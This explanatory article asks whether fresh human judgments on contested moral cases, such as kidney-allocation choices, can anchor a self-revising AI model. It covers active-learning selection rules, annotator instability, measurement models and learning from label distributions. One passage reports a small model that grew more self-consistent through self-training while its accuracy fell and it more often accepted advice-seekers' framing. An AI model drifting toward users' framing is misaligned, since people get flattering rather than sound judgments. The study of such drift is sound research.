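# Can fresh human judgments on contested moral cases anchor an AI model?

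## How active selection finds the cases people disagree about

AI developers collect moral judgments from people to train a model and to check it afterwards. A typical question describes two patients who need the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. The years of life and working hours favour B, while the dependent and the longer wait favour A.

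In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about this pair up to twenty times over two weeks. They gave the kidney to A in 52.9% of answers and to B in 47.1%. In another pair, one patient would gain 20 years, while the other would gain only 10, had no dependents and could not work after the operation. The first patient got the kidney in 99.7% of answers. A case like this, on which nearly everyone gives the same verdict, is settled. The evenly split pair is contested because large shares of people give opposite verdicts. Boerstler and colleagues draw the line at 75% agreement. Anyone checking an AI model against people has to choose which cases to ask them about, and the usual methods of choosing tend to pick contested ones.

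### A model that revises its own verdicts

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a few thousand such judgments and then lets it continue alone. The model gives a verdict on a case, criticizes the verdict and revises it, and the revised verdicts become the next round of training data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this kind of self-improvement to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by adjusting both their general principles and their judgments on particular cases until the two no longer conflict. The paper links this kind of coherence, in theory and in experiments, to greater accuracy and truthfulness.

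A model can also become more consistent while its judgment gets worse. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight arguments about each of a set of dilemmas from classic novels, compare the arguments in pairs, and learn from its own preferences. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it more often accepted the framing of people who asked for advice. The study tested one small model, with one run per set-up, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems. A check on consistency alone would have shown progress, and the researchers could see the drop in accuracy only because the fables came with reference answers the model hadn't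 helped write.

An anchor is a reference outside the model that can serve as a training target or as a test of whether the model has improved. A developer can add human judgments to the training data to move the model's verdicts towards them. To use the judgments as a test, the developer keeps them out of the training data and compares how often the model agrees with them before and after a revision. More agreement is evidence of improvement, while less agreement suggests drift, a change in verdicts without good reason. A judgment already used for training is a poor test of the same model, which may have memorised it.

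The obvious anchor for moral verdicts is a fresh judgment, which is a human verdict that the developer collects on a case after the model's training or self-revision. These judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer with many thousands of cases might afford only a few hundred.

### Disagreement and instability

The near-even split in the kidney case could have come about in two ways. Out of 100 people, 53 might always choose A and 47 always choose B. Or all 100 might choose at random, each with a 53% chance of choosing A. Surveying each person once would produce about the same count either way.

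Disagreement occurs when different people give different verdicts on the same case, and instability occurs when one person's verdict on a case changes over time even though nothing relevant has changed. Researchers who study annotators (the people who label data) make the same distinction. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), for instance, separates disagreement between annotators from one annotator's inconsistency on the same task at different times.

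Only asking people the same question repeatedly can distinguish the imaginary group of firm partisans from the coin-tossers. Boerstler and colleagues measure response stability as the share of a person's repeated answers that match the one they give most often. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. With two options, the measure runs from 50% to 100%. The firm partisans would score 100%, and the coin-tossers would average near 53% over many repetitions. The average for the kidney case was 86.4%, so most participants had a usual answer and departed from it about one time in seven.

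People can disagree with one another even when each person's judgments are largely stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which annotators assessed one another's labels. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between the annotators, such as how strict each one was, and from consistent patterns in who sided with whom. Little of it was random, so asking the same annotators again would have produced much the same disagreement.

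### Scoring cases by the model's uncertainty

Active selection uses a rule computed from the model to choose which cases people judge next. If a developer chose cases at random, most of the fresh judgments would only confirm what the model already predicts correctly. Machine learning researchers call this method active learning, and it saves a great deal of labour on well-behaved problems. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) needed 295 labelled images to train a classifier of handwritten digits to 5% error when they used the model's uncertainty to choose the images, compared with 835 when they chose at random.

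*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop for decisions about who should receive a kidney. A participant sees a pair of patients and picks one. A program then fits a model of the participant's preferences to all the answers so far and uses the model to choose the next pair. This repeats until the participant reaches the limit on questions.

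In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) list three assumptions behind the standard active learning loop: each case has a single true label, the person labeling it supplies that label without error, and all cases cost the same to label. Handwritten digits come close to meeting these assumptions. In contested moral cases, disagreement casts doubt on whether there is a single true label, and even one person may label the same case differently a week later.

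The simplest selection rule is to pick the cases for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, tested this rule on news headlines and named it uncertainty sampling. The model estimates the probability that each unlabelled case belongs to a category. The program picks a few cases just above 50% and the same number just below, a person labels them, and the program trains a new model on the enlarged set. For some categories, this reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500.

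For kidney choices, the same idea means selecting the pair closest to the model's decision boundary, where the model gives the two patients almost equal scores. These pairs tend to be close calls for people too. Boerstler and colleagues found that, on contested pairs, participants whose own weightings made the two patients almost equal gave less stable answers.

Another rule uses a vote among several models instead of a single prediction. Lewis and Gale describe an early version by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, which draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the existing labels and requests a new label only where the two differ. The theory assumes labels without noise and a classifier that gets every case right. Both assumptions fail when a rater gives different answers to the same case on different days.

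Practical versions train a committee of, say, ten models and measure how evenly their votes split. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses a common score called vote entropy, which is the sum of −*v* log *v* over all possible verdicts, where *v* is the share of the committee that votes for each verdict. With base-2 logarithms, a 5–5 split scores 1 bit, a 9–1 split 0.47 bits and a unanimous vote 0. The models need to be really different, because near-copies of one model can distort the count.

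But a vote ignores how confident each model is. If five models put the probability of A at 51% and five put it at 49%, the committee splits 5–5 and the case gets the top score, even though all ten predictions are nearly the same.

The mutual information rule repairs this. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, score a case by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. For a case with two possible verdicts and models that give A the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the calculation runs as follows:

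1. Average the predictions to get *p̄*.
2. Compute the entropy of that average, *h*(*p̄*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at either certainty.
3. Compute *h*(*p*) for each model separately and average the results.
4. Subtract: mutual information = *h*(*p̄*) − average of *h*(*p*ᵢ).

Step 2 measures how uncertain the models are when pooled, and step 3 measures how uncertain each is alone. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the models, and it equals the amount of information a label should provide about which model is right. All four cases below have an average prediction of 50%.

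| Predictions for verdict A | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model at 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half at 51%, half at 49% | 1 bit | 0.9997 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Half at 100%, half at 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The top row shows a divided public and models that have learned the division. Each model predicts that half of all answers will be A, so one more answer cannot show that any of them is wrong. The bottom row shows ignorance, because half the models predict that every answer will be A and half predict that every answer will be B. A single reliable answer would rule out half of them. The nearest-to-50% rule gives both cases the same score because it uses only the models' average prediction.

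Houlsby and colleagues object that, in classification, selecting cases by plain entropy fails to separate uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the observations. With two verdicts, this method is the same as ranking cases by how close the model's prediction is to 50%. In toy demonstrations, it repeatedly selects from regions where the observations are noisy. Gruber and colleagues make the same point about subjective tasks, where high entropy may come from the task itself and doesn't necessarily mean the model has more to learn.

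So selecting cases by mutual information should steer the budget away from contested cases once the models have learned where the public divides, but this depends on how the set of models is produced. Gal and colleagues produce theirs with little computation, from one network, by switching off random parts of it on each pass. Other developers train separate models on different samples of the data. If each contested case has only one stored answer, flexible models can memorise whichever unstable answers their samples contained. They will then make confident but conflicting predictions on contested cases, which will raise the mutual information score for those cases. Gruber and colleagues point to a different remedy from Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, which is to train a separate model to predict how much people will disagree on each case, and to select the cases where its prediction differs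 most from the main model's uncertainty.

### How far a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement

The nearest-to-50% rule finds contested cases only if the model is uncertain where people disagree, and the two overlap only partly. In *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, Brew, Greene and Cunningham compared classifier uncertainty with annotator disagreement on economic news articles. The rank correlation was about 0.6 for whether an article was relevant and 0.32 for whether it was positive or negative, where 1 would mean that uncertainty and disagreement put the articles in the same order.

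Those were simple classifiers that worked from word counts. Large language models raise a more basic difficulty, because many of them give confident answers on exactly the cases that split people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave eight language models fourteen kidney choices, sixty times each. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on questions about how to act in a given situation. Where people split about evenly, repeated answers from the same model usually still agreed more than 90% of the time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched the distribution of human verdicts well on dilemmas with high consensus and worse as consensus fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, they often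 defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable".

A developer who estimated uncertainty by sampling such a model's raw answers could therefore miss many contested cases, because the model would appear certain about them. The rule starts to find these cases when the model's probabilities come closer to the proportions of human answers, and training can help with this. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small set of human decisions, which made the models express more indecision, though their uncertainty still did not match people's.

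### A pool of 1,000 cases

When a model revises itself, another rule is to ask people again about every case where its current verdict differs from a stored one. This rule needs no probabilities. The stored verdict may be a label that a person gave earlier or the model's own verdict from before the revision. Lewis and Gale mention a similar rule, training on misclassified examples, and regard uncertainty sampling as a way to guess which examples those are when no labels exist yet.

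Traditional active learning collects one label per case, so this rule also requires relabelling some cases. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) compares the value of another label for an old case with that of a first label for a new one. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores labelled and unlabelled cases together and may send either kind to an annotator. Both treat a second label mainly as a way to correct mistakes in the first.

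A numerical example shows why active selection tends to pick contested cases. In the example, a pool contains 900 settled cases and 100 contested ones. One rater has judged every case once, and the developer has stored the answers. The rater's response stability is 99% on each settled case and 86% on each contested one, which are round figures close to those from the kidney study. The model always gives the rater's dominant answer.

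On the 900 settled cases, 1% of the stored answers differ from the rater's usual answer, which produces 9 conflicts with the model. On the 100 contested cases, 14% differ, which produces 14 more. The rule selects these 23 cases, of which 61% are contested, compared with 10% of the pool. The model gives the rater's usual answer on all 23, so a fresh answer would usually match the model's.

The rule multiplies the odds of drawing a contested case by 14, the ratio of the two rates of instability. The resulting increase in their share depends on how common they were in the original set. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were contested, the model would conflict with about 1.4 contested and 9.9 settled labels on average, so contested cases would go from 1% of the original set to 12% of the cases selected.

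The example assumes one rater and equal stability within each group. If stability varied within each group but the averages stayed the same, the expected totals would not change, but the rule would also favour the least stable of the contested cases. Having several raters would change the totals. Suppose each stored label came from a different person and the model always gave the majority verdict. On the three contested pairs that Boerstler and colleagues repeated in their larger study, the more popular patient received 63% of answers on average, compared with 99.5% on the three settled pairs. The model would conflict with about 37 contested and 5 settled labels, so nearly nine in ten of the selected cases would be contested. Most of these conflicts would come from disagreement between people, and some from instability in individual people's answers.

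A model that made errors of its own would weaken the effect. If it departed from the single rater's dominant answer on a random 5% of all cases, it would conflict with about 53 settled and 18 contested labels, and the contested share would be 25%. But language models do not change their verdicts at random. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and measured how often the models' verdicts flipped. Verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time when they originally blamed only the other person, 29.8% when they blamed only the narrator, 50.6% when they blamed everyone, and 54.0% when they blamed no one. People probably also disagree more about cases where blame is shared or absent. If so, the verdicts a revising model changed on its own would bring still more contested cases into the selection.

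## The view that unstable answers are noisy readings of a settled opinion

In the kidney study, the average participant gave their usual answer to a contested pair about six times in seven. Measurement error is one explanation for the other answers. On this view, the participant has a settled opinion about who should get the kidney, and each answer is a reading of that opinion, which can go wrong when the participant is tired or distracted. If a bathroom scale shows 70.2 kg and then 70.6 kg a minute later, the sensible conclusion is that the scale is imprecise, and the average of several readings is a better estimate than any one of them. Similarly, a developer should be able to recover a person's opinion by asking them the same question several times.

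If this view is right, instability mainly adds to the cost. Fresh judgments on contested cases could still anchor a model if the developer paid to collect enough repeats of each.

### The terms of the measurement model

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated an answer as the sum of a true value and an error that varies from one occasion to the next. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one survey and four in another because they remember badly. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter adapt this model to people who label data for AI. The true value now belongs to the case, and the error has three parts. Person *i*'s propensity to label case *j* correctly on occasion *t* is

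*μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

- *μ*ⱼ represents the true label of the case.
- *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of the case, which affects everyone who labels it. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.
- *ρ*ᵢ is the person's lasting tendency across cases. Someone without medical training may get health claims wrong every time.
- *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is situational noise, such as hunger or fatigue, which may be gone the next day.

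A curve such as the logistic function then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

So far, the model assumes that each case has one correct label, which is hard to defend for a close choice between two kidney patients. Chew and colleagues therefore add a version in which each annotator has their own true label, *μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how person *i* interprets case *j*. One annotator may always favour the patient with a dependent, while another always favours the patient who would gain more years. Neither is mistaken, because an answer is now an error only if it departs from the person's own view.

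*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives this version some support. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. They could choose several labels per item but chose only one in 83% of responses. Much of the variation came from differences between people rather than uncertainty within each person. Still, someone can answer decisively today and differently next month.

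The model also explains why answers are unstable mostly in contested cases. A participant might give their usual answer 99% of the time on a settled pair and 86% on a contested one, which correspond to propensities of about 4.6 and 1.8 on the logistic scale. If a tiring day lowers both by 1, the chance of the usual answer falls to 97.3% on the settled pair and 69.3% on the contested one. The same amount of noise therefore changes a person's answers much more when their view is closely balanced. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) found a similar pattern among five procurement experts who sorted sentences by the kind of persuasion in them. When the same sentence came up twice, the experts chose the same category about 71% to 90% of the time, and most of the reversals were on complex sentences, such as those that fitted more than one category.

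In the version of the model with one true label per case, a developer can reduce the error by asking more people. In the version where each person has their own true label, a second person's answer may differ because they hold a different opinion, so the developer has to ask the first person again.

Single answers from many people on many cases are enough to estimate some of the terms. A case that most people get wrong is difficult, and a person who differs from the others on most cases has a lasting tendency. But *δ*ᵢⱼ and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ both concern one person's answer to one case, so separating them takes at least two answers from the same person to the same case, as with the firm partisans and the coin-tossers. Even then, an error that every rater makes every time would bias the estimate of the true label.

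Researchers rarely collect such repeats. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers, a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026). Abercrombie and colleagues also ran repeat experiments on four language tasks and found that annotators were inconsistent around 25% of the time. This is close to the kidney result, because a person with 86% stability would give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

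### A test with four annotators

Chew and colleagues took the data for their case study from VariErr, a dataset designed to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. In *VARIERR NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators also wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the anonymized explanations, including their own, and marked whether each one made sense.

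In one pair, the first sentence gave the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the second followed from the first. All four annotators later rejected the explanation for this answer, including the one who wrote it, so it was probably a misreading. Another annotator answered "contradiction" and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it, so that answer is less clearly an error.

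Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the one with the most support among the four annotators. By this standard, errors depended more on the sentence pair than on the annotator, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the logistic scale. They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation for it. By this second standard, errors varied widely between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between sentence pairs (0.05). Pairs with more than one accepted label had about nine times higher odds of error than other pairs by the first standard, but about a third lower odds by the second. Annotators mostly stood by their labels for ambiguous pairs, even when others disagreed.

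Chew and colleagues conclude that the version with personal true labels describes this dataset better. But four people are too few to show how much annotators differ in general, and none of them labelled the same pair again from scratch. To estimate situational noise, the researchers scored each answer twice, once by its label alone and once taking the explanation into account, and treated the two scores as if they came from different occasions. The variation between these scores can't show what the annotator would have answered on another day, so the test leaves open how much of a person's instability is noise.

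### The cost of repeated answers

Suppose a person has a dominant answer, and let *e* be the chance that any one answer differs from it. If the answers are independent, the majority of three matches the dominant answer with probability (1 − *e*)³ + 3(1 − *e*)²*e*. The first term is the chance that all three answers match, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. The table gives the results for several levels of stability.

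| Response stability | Majority of three | Majority of five | 1/(1 − 2*e*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 1.04 |
| 86% | 94.7% | 97.8% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 6.25 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 25 |

The last column shows how the number of repeats grows as stability falls. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of *n* answers misses the dominant answer with probability at most exp(−*n*(1 − 2*e*)²/2). The number of answers that guarantees a given reliability therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 13 times as large at 60% stability as at 86%. The actual gap can be wider, because this bound is loose when answers are fairly stable. A person with 60% stability would have to answer more than sixty times to reach the 94.7% reliability that three answers achieve at 86% stability.

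Active selection therefore steers a developer towards the cases that need the most answers to settle. With 300 answers, a developer can cover 300 settled cases once each, at 99% reliability, or 60 contested cases five times each. A developer can also ask twice and ask a third time only when the first two answers differ. This gives the same verdict as the majority of three answers and, at 86% stability, takes 2.24 answers on average instead of three.

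Stability also varied widely between people around the 86% average. On the evenly split kidney pair, Boerstler and colleagues report that 15 participants never changed their answer, while 8 had a stability below 70%. This variation makes repeating the question less effective. If half the raters never changed their answer and the other half were 72% stable, the average would still be 86%, but the majority of three answers would match a rater's dominant answer only 90.4% of the time. Half the repeats would go to raters who didn't need them, and the other raters would need to answer more than three times.

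Repeated answers also have to be independent. A participant who remembers their first answer and gives it again will look stable without adding any information. Boerstler and colleagues tried to prevent this by switching the patients between left and right and shuffling the order of their features. They also spaced out the sessions, but this kind of schedule is hard to complete, and only 29 of the 82 people they recruited for the larger study gave all the answers requested.

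### Results of cleaning and re-asking

The second round of VariErr removed some of the disagreement. Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, and when Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped the rest, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.69 when they kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but this rule raises agreement almost automatically because it removes labels that other people reject. The annotators also saw everyone else's explanations next to their own, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them, not because they noticed a slip. After this self-check, the sentence pairs still had 1.50 different labels on average, down from 1.76.

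A cheaper approach is to discard suspicious labels without asking anyone again. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tried this on tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that people had labelled with moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. One filter removed the texts with the most disagreement. Another removed individual labels when the text resembled texts with other labels more than texts with the same label. The researchers then compared a classifier trained on the remaining data with one trained after removing the same amount of data at random.

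Removing out-of-place labels improved the classifier on all three collections. Removing the texts with the most disagreement clearly helped with the tweets, helped slightly with the Reddit comments, and did not help with the news articles. Each annotator of the news articles had looked for a single assigned theme, so two people could give the same sentence different labels without disagreeing.

This is weak evidence that the discarded labels were errors. The researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test set also became cleaner and probably easier. The filter for disagreement also removes contested cases without resolving them. One high-disagreement tweet celebrated the arrest of six police officers, and Mokhberian and colleagues note that its label depended on whether the annotator supported the police.

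Asking the same people again is a more direct test. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three annotators rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). They selected 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two, and added 30 texts with small or moderate differences as a control. Four months later, two of the annotators rated these 250 texts again. They recognised some of the texts but did not remember their earlier scores.

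The correlation between the two annotators' scores on these texts rose from below 0.25 in the first round to 0.678 in the second. Their second scores agreed more with each other than with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419). Measurement error would produce this pattern. When the scores for a text differ extremely, one annotator's first score was probably unusually far off, and chance errors that large seldom happen twice.

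For the same reason, the rise exaggerates what re-asking would achieve on ordinary texts. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators' first-round scores had correlated at 0.627, so re-asking raised agreement on the selected texts to roughly the pair's usual level. Gailit and colleagues later hired a fourth annotator, whose scores correlated with the two annotators' second-round scores at only 0.420 and 0.403. At least some of the new agreement was therefore particular to the two people who re-rated the texts.

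### People without a dominant answer

If a person has no dominant answer, repeating the question cannot reveal one. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant may be indifferent between two patients and choose A one day and B the next while applying the same standard both times. A majority vote would not reveal this indifference, because an odd number of answers to a two-way choice always produces a majority. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five answers would match their own majority answer 69% of the time on average, and would look like a person with a weak opinion.

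A defender of the measurement view can reply that indifference is also an opinion. If participants choose by comparing two scores, an indifferent participant's scores are almost equal. Over enough repeats, that participant's answers would split almost evenly, and the developer could record "no preference" instead of a winner. Boerstler and colleagues also think that AI tools for decisions like kidney allocation need to model when people are indifferent, because the patients care who gets the kidney.

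A developer could rarely collect enough answers to tell indifference from a weak preference. Distinguishing a person who favours A 60% of the time from one who chooses at random would take roughly 300 answers to the same question, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. No participant will answer the same question 300 times, so for the least stable people a developer can't tell whether they have an opinion to recover. Even 300 answers could not separate a settled opinion that a person reports with error from a judgment they form afresh each time, because both can produce the same 60–40 split.

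## The view that a model should learn the spread of answers

Supporters of the measurement view look for a settled opinion behind each person's answers. Supporters of perspectivism think the differences between people carry information and that developers should keep them in the data. On this second view, the model should learn the 53–47 split over the kidney. A developer who stores only the majority verdict loses that split, because the model then gets the same kind of label for the kidney pair as for the pair on which 99.7% of answers agreed.

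### The case against a single correct label

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowd workers how two terms in a medical sentence were related. One sentence said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. Workers disagreed about this sentence but not about a plainer one, which said that antibiotics were the first treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is useful because it can show which sentences are ambiguous.

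Aroyo and Welty also argue that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and depends mostly on agreement. They therefore think labels can go out of date, and they favour collecting new ones continually. For example, someone marking mentions of terrorists would have labelled Osama bin Laden differently before and after 2001. A perspectivist thus has a reason to want fresh judgments even if the model hasn't changed.

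Plank (2022) makes a more limited claim in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators and counts slips of attention as errors. Plank argues that the word "disagreement" wrongly suggests that only one answer can be right. This position allows for some measurement error, but it leaves developers to work out which answers are slips.

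In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the view. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each case but may then reduce them to one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels for training and testing. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which 13 radiologists each diagnosed 427 images. None of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images, so no radiologist held the full set of majority opinions. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

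### Ways to record ten answers

Suppose ten people judge a case, and six choose A while four choose B. A developer can record the result in several ways:

- A single label keeps only the majority verdict, A.
- A label distribution, or soft label, keeps the shares, 60% for A and 40% for B.
- A distribution over distributions also represents uncertainty about the shares. After only ten answers, the true share for A could easily be 50% or 70%.
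- Annotator-specific modelling keeps a record of who gave each answer, and the model learns to predict each person separately.

Developers usually train a model on a label distribution by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σₖ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *q*ₖ is the share of people who gave verdict *k*, and *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. This loss is also the average of the losses on the ten individual answers, so a developer can get the same effect by entering the case ten times in the training data, six times with A and four times with B. Cabitza and colleagues describe this copying as the easiest way to keep all the labels.

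The table shows the loss for three predictions on the 60/40 case.

| Predicted probability of A | Loss on the 60/40 split | Loss on the majority label, A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 95% | 1.229 | 0.051 |

When 60% of people choose one answer to a case, a model trained to predict that split incurs nearly twice as much loss for predicting 95% as for predicting 60%. If the model is trained on the majority label instead, predicting 95% incurs only a tenth as much loss as predicting 60%, and the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%. Training on majority labels therefore pushes a model toward near-certain predictions on cases where two in five people disagree with the majority.

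Cross-entropy is less useful for telling nearly even splits apart. Predicting 50% when the correct figure is 60% raises the loss by only 0.020, so a model that gave 50% for every contested case would score almost as well as one that correctly predicted which way people leaned.

A prediction of 50% is also ambiguous, because the public may be divided or the model may be uncertain. The mutual information rule distinguishes these cases by comparing several models. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) does so with a single model that predicts a distribution over the possible vote shares. Its data are 32,766 anecdotes from the online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 626,714 votes on who was to blame.

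With two verdicts, the model produces two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, instead of one probability. Its estimate of the share for A is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a larger sum means more confidence. For example, 6 and 4 give an estimate of 60% with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points, while 60 and 40 give the same estimate with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The loss for this method uses the number of votes for each verdict, so a 60–40 vote counts as stronger evidence than a 6–4 vote.

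Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, tested a similar method on 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five annotators had judged whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Measured against the majority labels, the models had an F1 score of about 0.67 whether they had learned from majority labels or from vote shares. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. A model that predicted a distribution over the number of votes did no worse on F1 and matched the annotators' splits better. A developer who checked only the majority verdict would have missed this improvement. Plank found that most papers on new methods for learning from label variation still evaluated them against single labels.

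### The number of raters needed to measure a share

If a share *q* of the population favours A, the share favouring A in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). If 60% of the population favours A, the standard error is 15.5 percentage points with 10 raters and 4.9 points with 100. With 10 raters, there is a 17% chance that most will choose B and a 20% chance of a tie.

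Perspectivists often recommend panels not much larger than this. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for a question with two possible answers, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall distribution of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence. But their results for different panel sizes sum the answers to 30 sentences, which hides some of the error on each one. With 15 raters, the standard error on a single case that splits 60/40 would still be 12.6 percentage points.

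Small panels can also make a contested case look settled. In one of the *Scruples* anecdotes, the author shut the door on a salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested", and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. Even if 20% of the forum's members would have voted differently, seven votes would have had a 21% chance of being identical.

A developer with 300 fresh judgments could measure the split on 30 cases with 10 raters each, or on three cases with 100 raters each. The developer could also ask one person about each of 300 cases and test the model's predictions as a group. If the model predicts that 60% of people would choose answer A in every case, about 180 of the answers should be A, with a standard error of 8.5 answers. This would test the average prediction quite precisely, but it could miss large errors on particular cases. For example, the model would also pass if the true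 share were 90% on half the cases and 30% on the other half.

### Predicting each annotator separately

Knowing who is answering can make an evenly split case much easier to predict. On the kidney pair, a model that always predicted A would match 52.9% of answers, while one that predicted each participant's usual answer would match 86.4%, the average response stability. If all the participants had answered at random, knowing who they were would have helped very little.

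In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tried this on moral judgments. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had marked for moral themes such as care, loyalty and purity. Most tweets had three or four annotations. For each theme, their model predicted whether a given annotator would see a virtue, a vice or neither. It processed the text with BERT, a language model, and an added layer adjusted the prediction for the annotator.

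A simple version of this layer learned three numbers for each annotator, representing how readily that person chose each answer. A larger version learned a separate set of weights on 256 features of the text for each annotator, so it could also represent what that person reacted to. The researchers tested both versions on tweets the model had not seen in training. The average F1 score on individual annotators' labels, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 62.6 without the extra layer, 66.8 with the simple version and 72.8 with the larger one.

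This suggests that some of the disagreement came from lasting differences between annotators, because random slips would not have helped the model predict labels on new tweets. But part of the gain may have come from the layer learning about the topics each group of annotators saw, since different groups had worked on largely different tweets.

The larger version did worse at predicting a group verdict. When Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the aggregated labels, it scored well below a standard model trained on those labels. The average relied on predictions of how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never seen, which probably added noise. A developer who wants both individual and group predictions therefore needs annotators whose cases overlap.

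### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, an open competition that compared methods from 15 teams. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another, but not moral judgment. In one part, teams predicted the distribution of labels on each item, and in the other, they predicted each annotator's own label.

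The organisers replaced cross-entropy, which had shown some counterintuitive properties, with measures of distance between the predicted and actual shares. For a two-way question, half of this distance is the average error in the predicted share. On the irony data, that error was about 21 percentage points for the winning system and about 26 for a baseline that predicted the most common training distribution for every item.

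That improvement seems small, but much of the winner's remaining error may come from the irony items having only about five raters each. On an item with a true share of 60%, even a model that predicted exactly 60% would miss the share among five raters by about 17 points on average.

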